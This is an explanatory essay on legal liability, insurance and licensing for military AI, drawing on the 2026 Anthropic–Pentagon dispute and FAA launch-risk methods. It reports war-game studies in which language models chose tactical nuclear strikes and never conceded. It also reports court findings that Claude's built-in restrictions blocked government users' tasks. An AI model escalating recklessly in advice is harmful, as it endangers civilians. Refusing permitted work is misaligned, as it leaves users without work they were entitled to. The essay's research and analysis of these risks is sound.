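The contractor defence can leave an injured person with no one to sue. It protects the company because the government made the decision, and the government is immune for the same reason. The landowners in *Yearsley* could at least seek compensation from the government. The launch scheme also avoids this problem in most cases, because the company stays liable and insured.

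Supporters reply that taxpayers would bear the cost of claims anyway through higher prices. This is a reason for the government to pay victims directly, but it doesn't justify leaving them without compensation. Brennan argued in his *Boyle* dissent that the threat of a claim should lead companies to prevent injuries that cost less to prevent than to compensate, so liability might save the government money overall. Neither he nor the majority had figures for what liability would cost.

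Congress could make the state pay without exposing suppliers to lawsuits. As *Hencely* notes, Congress already requires people with claims against contractors who carried out atomic weapons tests to sue the United States instead. A similar law for military AI would let the farmer's family bring a claim without showing whether the Army or the company had chosen the design. But Congress would also have to remove the government's immunity for combat and for discretionary decisions, or the family's case would fail for the same reasons as before.

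## The view that companies should limit military use through contracts

The contractor defence assumes that the military decides how to use a product and the supplier only builds it. Some AI developers also want a say in how their models are used, and have asked for contract terms that forbid certain military uses, including some lawful ones. In 2026 the Pentagon stopped accepting such terms, and it has been in court for most of the year with Anthropic, the company that refused to drop them.

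### What a developer knows about its model

Developers' main argument for limits is that they know their models' weaknesses better than the buyer does. Anthropic made this argument in emails to the Pentagon between December 2025 and March 2026, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the limits came from the company's understanding of how its Claude models behave and fail, and that it was not second-guessing how the military operates. Anthropic thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be.

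On this view, a developer that knows its model confuses tractors with tanks should be free to keep it out of a drone that picks its own targets. Refusing means giving up revenue, which makes the developer's warning about the model more believable. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business because of the dispute, although the publicity also helped make Claude the most downloaded app in Apple's store for a time.

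Anthropic's other refusal, over mass surveillance of Americans, rested only partly on reliability. The company feared that Claude might collect more information about people than its user intended, but it also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address, and that dropping its limits would contradict its values. Training a model does not make a company an authority on what the law should forbid, so the argument from expertise is much stronger for weapons than for surveillance.

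### The Pentagon's answer

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, negotiated for the Pentagon. He objected mainly that Anthropic's terms would constrain the department "beyond what is in the law". By this argument, one company cannot write the military's rules, because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI firm. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations.

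Michael also worried that a commander under missile attack might not have time to call Anthropic for an exception to one of its limits. He said the company's leaders had told officials in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to make such calls in real time. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. News reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use.

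The phone call is Michael's best evidence because it would have given the company a role during an operation. But Anthropic offered the call as a way around a limit, and the court in California found no sign that the company had sought any other part in operational decisions. The Pentagon had also used Claude under both limits since at least March 2025 without treating them as a security risk.

### From the January memo to the ban

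On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued the AI strategy that also made some of the Pentagon's internal safety checks easier to waive. It gave officials 180 days to add "any lawful use" language to every contract for AI services. This language lets the military use a supplier's AI for any lawful purpose, even if the supplier's own policy forbids it. The Pentagon had already asked Anthropic for these terms the previous autumn, as a condition of putting Claude on its GenAI.mil platform. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

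Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

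Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even on work unrelated to defence. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. On 4 March Michael was still emailing Amodei about contract language, and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

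### OpenAI's agreement

Hours after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it had reached its own deal with the Pentagon. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) examines the parts of the agreement that OpenAI has disclosed. The agreement permits "any lawful use" and refers to existing laws and Pentagon policies on autonomous weapons and surveillance. OpenAI says the contract fixes those rules "as they exist today", but it has not published the full text.

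Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic, and some users boycotted OpenAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted the company had rushed the deal, and on 2 March he announced an amendment. The amendment bars the military, "consistent with applicable laws", from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also said defence intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use its services.

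| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's amended agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Forbidden | Allowed where law and Pentagon policy allow them |
| Surveillance of Americans | Mass surveillance forbidden | Intentional domestic surveillance forbidden |
| Who interprets the limits | The company sought this power | Mainly the government |
| Control after delivery | None | Access, monitoring and blocking, by OpenAI's account |

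Tillipman warns that the word "intentionally" could make the ban ineffective. If an analyst asks the model to map a foreign smuggling ring and the answer includes the private messages of 50 Americans, the Pentagon could say it never intended to watch them.

OpenAI says it kept technical controls that Anthropic did not have, which makes its position stronger than its critics allowed. It runs its models only in the cloud, can update the filters that check requests, and involves staff with security clearances. The Pentagon therefore accepted a supplier with more power to interrupt its work than Anthropic, which it expelled because it feared interruption. It seems to have treated the two companies differently because of who decides what the limits mean.

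The agreements that the Pentagon announced in May with eight companies, including OpenAI, likewise allow "lawful operational use". By September, the Pentagon's technology chief said that 90% of its classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). Officials expected to move the rest by October. Anthropic's refusal therefore kept its model out of the disputed uses but did not stop the Pentagon from finding suppliers that would accept its terms.

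### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

The first law lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco set aside the designation made under this law. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had not given it a hearing first. She also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

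Lin relied heavily on how the Pentagon runs Claude. Once Anthropic delivers a model, it cannot see the military's prompts, change the model or shut it down. The Pentagon and cloud companies test any new version, which has to replace the old one entirely. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin added that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

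Challenges under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go to the federal appeals court in Washington, which ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a full account of the opinions. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that no bad motive is necessary. Anthropic might have no way to switch Claude off, but it shapes each new version through training, and the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever.

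The majority also feared that overly constrained models could stop working mid-operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The judges noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had blocked government users' tasks more than once. In the one case Lin described, a health agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

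On free speech, the majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its opinions on AI regulation.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the law's other verbs, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it covers deceptive acts but not the open enforcement of a contract. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label. Her warning is persuasive because every developer shapes its models through training, so the majority's reading could apply to all eight companies in the May agreements. The majority replied that the president and the defence secretary are responsible for weighing these risks.

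On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because that court has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

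As of the start of December 2026, the exclusion under the 2018 law therefore still stands. Neither ruling stops a company from offering its AI on limited terms or obliges the Pentagon to accept them. The courts disagree about what else the Pentagon may do to a company that refuses broader terms.

### What a contract can enforce

Tillipman, who directs government procurement law studies at George Washington University, thinks both companies were relying on a weak tool. A contract binds only the parties that sign it. They can rewrite it privately, and the public may never see it.

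What a supplier can do when it objects to the government's conduct also depends on the type of contract. Under a standard contract, it must usually keep working and seek a remedy later, normally money. An Other Transaction agreement, a flexible defence contract outside the standard federal purchasing rules, does not include even that procedure unless the parties write one in. Anthropic's July 2025 award was an Other Transaction agreement. OpenAI has not said what type of contract it signed.

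If the Army broke its contract by putting a language model into the drone that hit the farmer's tractor, the developer might win the dispute, but only two years after the farmer's death. His family would normally have no rights under the contract because they did not sign it.

A supplier can also threaten to end the contract, but by then the forbidden use may already have happened. The threat may also not work in wartime. The Washington Post reported that commanders had come to depend on Claude, so the administration was ready to use government powers to keep it until a replacement was available.

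The military often gets an AI model through another company rather than directly from its developer. Claude reached classified networks through Palantir's Maven Smart System, so the limits on its use depended partly on Palantir's separate agreements with Anthropic and the Pentagon. Tillipman also cites a Washington Post report that Claude generated proposed targets in the Iran campaign. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons does not appear to forbid this as long as a person orders each strike. The limit would cover the drone that chose the tractor, but not Maven if it marked the tractor for an officer to approve.

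Technical controls can do more, because a filter can block a request before anyone acts on the answer. OpenAI calls its controls a "safety stack". But Hegseth has told officials in a memo to use models free of policy limits on lawful military use. Nobody outside the deal knows whether the stack or the "any lawful use" clause would prevail if the stack blocked a lawful request. Altman has told staff that they "do not get to make operational decisions", and that he hopes OpenAI's models will be good enough for the government to tolerate the stack. He also expected at least one rival, probably xAI, to offer the military whatever it wanted.

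The Pentagon has most reason to fear a filter that works, because soldiers could die if it wrongly blocks a request during an attack on a base. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) makes this point against Lin's decision, arguing that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vital supplier creates by reserving control over lawful uses. Testing the filter beforehand would reduce the danger, but only if the supplier tells the military what the filter blocks.

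### How launch companies refuse

A launch company can also turn down a customer. If it refuses to fly a satellite because it distrusts the satellite's fuel tank, the owner can try another company. But the second company must meet the same casualty limit, and the FAA can review the satellite whoever launches it, so the safety of people under the flight path does not depend on the first company's refusal.

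When Anthropic turned down the Pentagon, its limits did not apply once another supplier took over the work. The Pentagon's own rules on autonomous weapons still applied, but the Pentagon can waive or rewrite them. A supplier's limits help someone living near a military target only while the military needs that supplier.

Launch companies also control the launch itself, which is the dangerous step. A mission director who finds a faulty valve can stop the countdown and make the customer wait. A developer that has handed its model to the military can't stop the military from using it, so the developer has to raise its concerns when it negotiates the contract.

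### Help for the state or a substitute

A supplier's refusal can help a state meet its legal duties if officials treat it as information. Amodei's emails gave the Pentagon, unprompted, some of the information that Boutin thinks a state must get from its suppliers. If officials later put a similar model into an autonomous weapon without careful tests, they could hardly claim that they had no warning.

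Contractual limits cannot replace the state's own checks, because a supplier can bargain the limits away. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the talks, and OpenAI rewrote a key term within days of a public backlash. A weapons review that relied on either company's terms could be out of date within a week.

An "any lawful use" clause gives civilians no extra protection, because the military must already obey the law. It also doesn't ensure that the software works well enough, since an honest targeting mistake may be lawful. The government mostly decides for itself what is lawful, and a court may not examine that decision until long afterwards, if ever.

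Tillipman wants Congress and the courts to settle these questions. A statute would bind the Pentagon and every supplier, and legislators would have to debate it in public. Michael's objection to limits that go beyond the law would no longer apply, because the statute would make those limits law. Senator Gillibrand's June bill, for example, would ban most autonomous weapons, whichever company made them. The Pentagon could still object that Congress had chosen the wrong limits.

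Congress needs to hear about the weaknesses of these systems from the people who build them. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that the September ruling may make contractors more careful about discussing disputes with the Pentagon publicly. If so, the next developer with doubts about its model may not share them publicly.

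## Whether the risks of military AI can be estimated well enough to license or insure

Anthropic judged that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. A licensing office would have to turn a judgement like that into a number, such as a maximum error rate, and an insurer into a price. People who advocate licensing or compulsory insurance assume that someone can calculate these numbers. The FAA estimates the risks of rocket launches, but its estimates are much rougher than a limit of 0.0001 casualties per launch suggests.

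### Where the launch numbers come from

The FAA's casualty estimate depends on how likely a rocket is to fail and how many people a failure would hurt. The second number is fairly reliable because analysts calculate it area by area from population maps and models of falling debris, as Brennan, Kousky and Macauley describe in *More Than a Wing and a Prayer* (2009).

The chance of failure is harder to estimate, because a new rocket has no flight record. For the first two flights, the company has to rely on the record of other rockets developed in similar circumstances. The FAA's *Probability of Failure Analysis*, a draft guide from August 2025, includes an example based on 67 first and second flights of new rockets by new operators, of which 19 (28%) failed. In the riskiest subgroup, defined by the developer's experience and whether the engine was new, 10 of 14 (71%) failed. According to the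 guide, a rocket's real reliability is typically far below its design target until the design is very mature.

After two flights, the rocket's own record counts. The FAA's *Guide to Probability of Failure Analysis for New Expendable Launch Vehicles* (2005) gives these estimates for single-use rockets:

| Record so far | Estimated chance that the next launch fails | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 2 successes | 28% | 0–55% |
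| 8 successes | 9% | 0–18% |
| 6 successes and 2 failures | 28% | 10–46% |

The ranges are wide, and there is at least a one-in-five chance that the true figure lies outside them. The 2005 guide uses the top of such a range for a rocket's first flights, so a new rocket starts with a deliberately pessimistic figure. For later flights, the 2025 draft adds that the company should reconsider its method if the two most recent failures came much closer together than the prediction implies. At a predicted failure rate of 5%, that means no more than 13 flights apart.

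Insurers told GAO in 2012 that they considered a rocket reliable after five to ten successful launches, and that they expected to charge more for new rockets than for established ones.

### What the same calculation would need for a drone

The drone that searches for armoured vehicles has a counterpart for each of these inputs, but some of them are much harder to measure.

| Input for a launch | Counterpart for the drone | Main difficulty |
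|---|---|---|
| Failures of similar rockets | Mistakes by similar recognition software | Strike records are secret, and nobody may check who died |
| Debris model | Area in which the warhead kills | Small, because armies test their warheads |
| Population map | Civilians and vehicles near the target | People flee, hide and return during a war |
| Cautious value for a new rocket | Assumed error rate for new software | No public record to base it on |

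Suppose the drone mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a military one, and 50 civilian vehicles are in the search area, each with one person inside. If each mistake kills that person, the expected casualties are 50 × 0.001 × 1 = 0.05. That is 500 times the FAA's limit for a launch. An army might still accept the risk if the tanks were about to attack a town, but it would know how large the risk was when it decided.

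In one respect, the risks of drone software are easier to estimate than those of rockets. Testers can cheaply run recognition software on 3,000 recorded civilian vehicles, but nobody can launch a new rocket 3,000 times before its first commercial flight. If the software made no mistakes, testers could be 95% confident that its error rate in those conditions was below one in 1,000. The recordings would have to be independent of one another and of the training data, since 3,000 pictures of the same ten tractors would be weak evidence. The licensing office or insurer would also need access to the results.

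Compiling a record of past accidents also requires agreement on what went wrong. In Crootof's account of Iran Air Flight 655, the ship's Aegis system labelled the airliner as a fighter. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output. The accident is a machine error in Crootof's account but a failure to trust the machine in theirs. Experts still disagree about one of the most closely studied cases nearly 40 years later, so an ordinary strike on a tractor will be harder to classify.

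### How a tested error rate can mislead

Under the FAA's *14 CFR 450.115* (2020), a launch company must say how closely the conditions behind its benchmark data match those of the planned flight. The same comparison is essential for the drone. If testers used video from a dry summer, the one-in-1,000 figure may not hold in snow or smoke, or in a country where farmers drive different tractors. Testers can repeat the trials for each condition they think of, though the danger from conditions nobody thought to test would remain. Testing ten conditions with 3,000 vehicles each would take 30,000 recordings, which is expensive but possible.

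An enemy will also try to create such conditions. A rocket's failure rate doesn't normally depend on anyone trying to make it fail, but an army that learns how the drone recognises tanks can cover them with farm tarpaulins or park them among tractors. The developer might then retrain the drone to attack covered vehicles, which would put farmers at greater risk. Testers can play the enemy, as the Senate committee's draft defence bill would encourage, but they can't be sure of finding every trick.

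A software update requires new tests, and it can also make the drone's combat record less relevant. The FAA considers the change from one early version of SpaceX's Falcon 9 to the next significant enough to make earlier flights less relevant, but it considers refinements to guidance software minor. Retraining the drone's recognition software is more like fitting a new engine, because that software decides what to attack. A developer that retrained it every month might never build up a combat record for any one version.

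Many copies of the same software can also fail together. Suppose an army launches 1,000 drones in a day, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of killing one bystander by mistake. On average, one person dies. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of ten or more deaths is only about one in 10 million. The FAA uses that probability as its threshold for the maximum probable loss (MPL), so at its value of $3 million per casualty, the developer would need about $30 million of insurance, not counting property damage.

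Suppose instead that an update has a one-in-1,000 chance of containing a flaw that makes all 1,000 drones choose wrongly. The average is still one death a day, but the loss at the same threshold is 1,000 deaths, or $3 billion. That is six times the most that the FAA can require a launch company to insure. The insurer would therefore need to know how often each drone failed and also how likely the drones were to fail together, which ordinary tests of single drones would not measure.

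### Whether people correct the software

If an officer approves each strike, the risk also depends on how well the officer catches the software's mistakes. Critics of decision-support systems often warn of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The opposite fault, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice even when it is good.

Kahn and colleagues tested both with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Each cadet looked at ten aircraft for a few seconds and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether they were friendly or hostile. In most rounds, the cadets then received advice, labelled as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in an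 earlier survey covering nine countries.

In the easier rounds, the comparison group followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials. The cadets were less than half as likely to do so, according to Defense One (2026). The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively as when it was still being tested. Whether the adviser was human made little difference.

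The researchers suggest that military education and familiarity with AI helped, but say they cannot prove it. A simpler possible explanation is that the cadets could more often see the right answer for themselves, so they had less reason to follow bad advice. They identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, against 52% for the comparison group, which is close to guessing. An officer looking at a blurred drone video may be more like the comparison group.

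In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Shereshevsky, Shandler and Gross built a close replica of a real military targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The experiment found too little trust in the software and no sign of automation bias. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if many civilians might die, according to Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). More detailed information closed the gap, and the study's abstract, quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), likewise reports that explanations from the system reduced distrust of it.

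This study is better evidence about targeting than the aircraft task because it used military personnel and a realistic system. Shereshevsky warns against relying too much on a single study. Reluctance to approve a strike in an experiment also doesn't show how an officer would behave after reviewing targets for 12 hours in a war.

People's behaviour may also change as the software improves. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Suppose one recommended target in 100 is wrong and officers catch half of these mistakes, so one recommendation in 200 leads to a wrong strike. A better version is wrong only once in 1,000, but officers trust it more and catch only one mistake in ten. The software's error rate has fallen tenfold, but the rate of wrong strikes has fallen less than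 sixfold. Testers would have to measure the officers and the software together, and again after a major improvement.

These experiments also could not measure what the software leaves out. A commentary in War on the Rocks (2026) argues that AI can narrow a commander's options before the commander knows there was a choice. If Maven ranks three ways to strike a building but omits waiting until the families upstairs have left, an officer can choose carefully from the list and still miss the best option.

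### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Commanders may also ask a language model what to do next, and often there is no correct answer to test its advice against. Researchers have instead studied whether models tend to escalate.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 86% of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing.

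In Payne's war games, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. In two of the games with a deadline, Gemini's output cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint just before GPT-5.2 launched a large nuclear attack. A tester who had watched only the games without a deadline would also have expected restraint. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change.

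*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, seems more reassuring. It tested eight models on 151 situations, with variations, and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers. In the questions about escalation, each model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers, though some threatened to use them in over a fifth.

GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the gap does not come only from testing different models. Part of it is arithmetic, because a model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would have about a 28% chance of using them at least once in 16 turns, the average game length in Payne's study. The rest probably comes from the set-up, since Payne's models were trying to win against an opponent that was also escalating.

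The answers were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times with the options in random order. In the escalation questions, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases. In 24%, it chose a nuclear option at least once and a non-nuclear option at least once. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea but only 10% when advising the United States, although some of that gap may reflect real differences in strategy. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when asked to reason in Japanese instead of English.

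These tests don't measure the probability that a model in military use will help start a war. The researchers tested models without the instructions, documents and human staff that would surround them in a headquarters, and Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. The results can still count against a model, because advice that changes when a commander repeats a question is a poor basis for a decision. Consistent advice isn't enough to pass a model either. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, and it also chose nuclear use most often.

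### What insurers will cover

Insurers can cover a risk they can't estimate precisely, as they do for new rockets, but they need some way to limit their potential losses. Ordinary liability policies usually exclude war. Insurers sell separate war cover for ships and aircraft, often on terms that let them cancel it or raise the price at a few days' notice. These terms protect the insurer when fighting breaks out, but they would make the cover little use to a drone developer legally required to stay insured throughout a war.

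Some insurers are also avoiding AI risks in civilian life. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm caused by generative AI, which produces text or images. But Tran reports that major insurers are testing policies for losses from chatbots' false statements. Tran argues that private insurance works best when it is easy to identify the victims and measure the harm soon afterwards. A business's losses from a chatbot's mistake fit that description. Tran puts AI mistakes in nuclear command systems in a very different group, where harm spreads quickly across borders and governments have to respond together.

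An insurer could still offer a drone developer a fixed amount of cover, such as $50 million, because the insurer's loss could not exceed that sum. The developer, the state or the victims would bear any loss above the limit, and the limit would not make the danger easier to estimate.

### Tests at home, attacks in war and advice to commanders

A domestic test or training flight of a military drone is similar enough to a rocket launch for the FAA's method to work. Suppose one test flight in 100 goes out of control, the system for bringing the drone down fails once in 1,000 attempts, and a crash outside the range would cause 0.5 casualties on average. The expected casualties are 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.000005 per flight, a twentieth of the FAA's limit. The figures would be rough for a new drone, but the tester controls the site, knows who lives nearby and can stop flying after an accident. Records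 of flights, crashes and near misses for each version of the software would soon improve the estimates. Insurers could probably price this risk, since the accident would not happen in a war and investigators could reach the wreckage.

The risk of an autonomous attack in combat can be estimated only under specific conditions. Testers could say, for example, that a drone mistakes fewer than one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a military one in daylight, in open desert and against vehicles like those in the tests. A licence could limit the drone's use to those conditions. Testers could not give a reliable figure for the whole war, because they would not know where commanders would send the drone or how the enemy would respond.

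The number of attacks matters as much as the error rate. Shereshevsky gives the example of human analysts who find 100 targets in a year and an AI system that produces 50 a day. At a 1% error rate, the analysts make one mistake a year and the system makes about 180.

Only evidence from real strikes could show how often the drone is wrong in battle. An army could pick 300 strikes at random and have independent investigators find out who was hit, using video, witnesses and visits where possible. If they found no mistakes, the army could be 95% confident that the error rate was below 1%. The sample would have to be random because investigating only strikes that families or journalists complained about would miss deaths nobody reported.

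Recommendations to commanders are the hardest to assess. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, point out that such recommendations are hard to verify independently when time is short. The outcome also depends on the officer, who could catch a wrong recommendation before it causes harm or make a bad decision by ignoring a correct one.

An army could use exercises to measure how often officers approve mistaken target recommendations. It could add known mistakes to Maven's list, such as a tractor marked as a missile launcher, and count how many the officers approved. A second group could work on the same targets without the software for comparison. The army could then check logs of accepted and rejected recommendations from real operations to see whether officers behaved the same way outside an exercise. *AI for Military Decision Making*, from Georgetown University's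 research centre CSET, proposes that officers in each unit record AI flaws and user mistakes, much as the military services already record mishaps.

An exercise cannot give an error rate for advice on whether to escalate a crisis, because even experts disagree about the right answer. Jensen and colleagues suggest putting their scenarios to human experts, which would at least show whether a model recommends threatening nuclear war more often than the people it might advise.

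## Whether protection from liability makes contractors less careful

A drone developer may take less care if an insurer pays for its mistakes. Economists call this problem moral hazard. A company that the government shields from claims may likewise test its product less. Supporters of developer liability worry about this effect, while anyone who would shield suppliers has to assume that something else keeps them careful.

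### When a company and the government share the danger

Brennan and two other economists modelled moral hazard in rocket launches. In their model, both the company and the government influence the danger. The company builds the rocket. The government sets safety rules and, when they wrote in 2009, an Air Force officer could destroy the rocket in flight. If an accident hurts outsiders, the company covers losses up to the maximum probable loss (M in the model), and the government covers the rest. The model leaves out the ceiling on the government's share.

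The argument then runs as follows:

1. The best result for society is the one with the lowest total of expected harm and spending on care.
2. Each side looks only at its own spending and its own share of the harm.
3. The company therefore ignores the benefit of its care in reducing losses above M, and the government ignores the benefit of its care in reducing the part below M.
4. At least one side takes less care than would be best, and perhaps both do.

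The company cuts back if:

∫ (x − M) × f_L(x) dx < 0, taken over all losses x greater than M

Here x is the size of the loss, and f_L(x) is the change in the probability of that loss when the company spends one more dollar on care. The result is negative if the company's care reduces the harm the government would pay for. The published condition uses x instead of (x − M) because it leaves out the first M that the company still owes after a large accident. The correction reduces the effect but does not remove it.

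Suppose a rocket has a 1-in-10,000 chance of an accident that leads to $900 million in claims, and M is $100 million. Either side could halve that chance with an extra inspection.

| | Company inspects | Government inspects |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the inspection | $30,000 | $42,000 |
| Average harm prevented | $45,000 | $45,000 |
| Saving for the side that inspects | $5,000 | $40,000 |

The company should inspect, because its inspection costs less than the harm it prevents. The government should not inspect as well, because a second inspection would cost $42,000 and prevent only another $22,500 of harm. But neither side saves enough from inspecting to cover its own costs, so neither inspects.

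The example sets the probability of the accident far too high. At the FAA's threshold of one in 10 million, the inspection would prevent $45 of harm, and the company would ignore $40 of it. If the FAA's estimates are right, the government's promise to pay for larger accidents gives launch companies almost no reason to be careless. The model gives more reason to worry about the government, which pays nothing towards smaller, more likely accidents.

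Insurance can also weaken the company's incentive to prevent losses below M, because an insurer that cannot tell how careful the company is will charge the same premium either way.

### Full protection in return for care

Brennan and colleagues would prefer the government to pay for all harm to outsiders if the company has taken due care, meaning the level of care that is best for society. A company that took less care would pay for all the harm itself. In the example, a company that skipped the inspection would face average claims of $90,000, so it would spend $30,000 on the inspection to avoid them. The government would bear the remaining risk, which would give it a reason to take care too.

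This kind of conditional indemnification works only if someone can observe care accurately. An inspection record shows that an engineer looked at a valve, but not how closely. If investigators wrongly blamed a careful company after a disaster, the company could go bankrupt. The economists accept that sharing the loss may be the best available rule where nobody can judge care reliably. Conditional indemnification would also encourage too many launches, since a careful company would pay nothing for the danger that remained.

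Their main caveat is that taxpayers pay the claims against a government agency, so the Air Force may worry less about the cost than a private company would. It may still fear public anger, and officials might even take too much care if people under a flight path have an influential member of Congress. People living near a foreign battlefield have no such influence over the Pentagon.

### What the launch record can show

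The government has never had to pay its share of a launch claim, but this does not show that its promise to pay is harmless. In a 2002 study, the FAA called the liability scheme's direct effect on launch safety "minimal" and found it hard to separate from the effect of strict safety rules at federal launch sites.

Launch companies also have their own reasons to be careful. A failed launch destroys the rocket, may ground the next one and can drive customers away. Brennan and colleagues point out that if the care needed to protect the rocket also protects the public, liability to outsiders may make no difference to how careful the company is.

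However, some safety measures, such as self-destruct systems, protect the public but not the rocket. Losing a vehicle also deters a company less if it expects to lose prototypes, as SpaceX does with Starship. In these cases the public depends more on the FAA's rules than on the company's self-interest.

There is no good comparison group either. Flights under experimental permits lack the government's promise, but they are test flights, so they would probably fail more often anyway.

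### Evidence from nuclear power

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what the nuclear power industry can owe after an accident. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), each plant site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 covered reactors contribute up to $158 million per reactor, plus a possible 5% surcharge. The insurance and contributions, including the surcharge, total about $16.3 billion, which is also the limit on the industry's liability.

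Legal Planet's *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S* (2016) argues that this pooling leaves owners with no reason to consider the cost of dangers specific to their own plants. That criticism is fair for the shared layer, where the owner of the damaged reactor pays the same as everyone else, but less so for the private insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds that insurers put considerable effort into pricing the risk at each site, although policy limits protect them from the largest losses.

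*Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) simulated how the shared layer affects safety. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, regulators required new safety systems but set no common deadline. The simulation estimated how long a profit-seeking plant owner would wait before installing them.

| Payment per reactor after an accident | Wait if every owner pays the same | Wait if owners with the new system pay 30% less |
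|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 3.81 years | 3.64 years |
| $65 million | 3.58 years | 1.65 years |
| $105 million | 3.43 years | 0.54 years |

In the simulation, rewarding safer owners made a much larger difference than raising the payment for everyone. The simulation assumed that the system cuts a reactor's annual chance of an accident from 0.03% to 0.027%. With a payment of $105 million, that reduction saves the owner only about $3,000 a year on average. But the owner must also contribute when any other reactor has an accident. With about 100 reactors, the chance of an accident somewhere is about 3% a year, so a 30% discount for safer owners is worth about $945,000 a year to each.

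The exact waiting times depend on assumed costs. Dubin and Rothwell also found that real plants with more equipment failures and operator errors installed one of the systems sooner. This finding fits the model but does not test the effect of liability.

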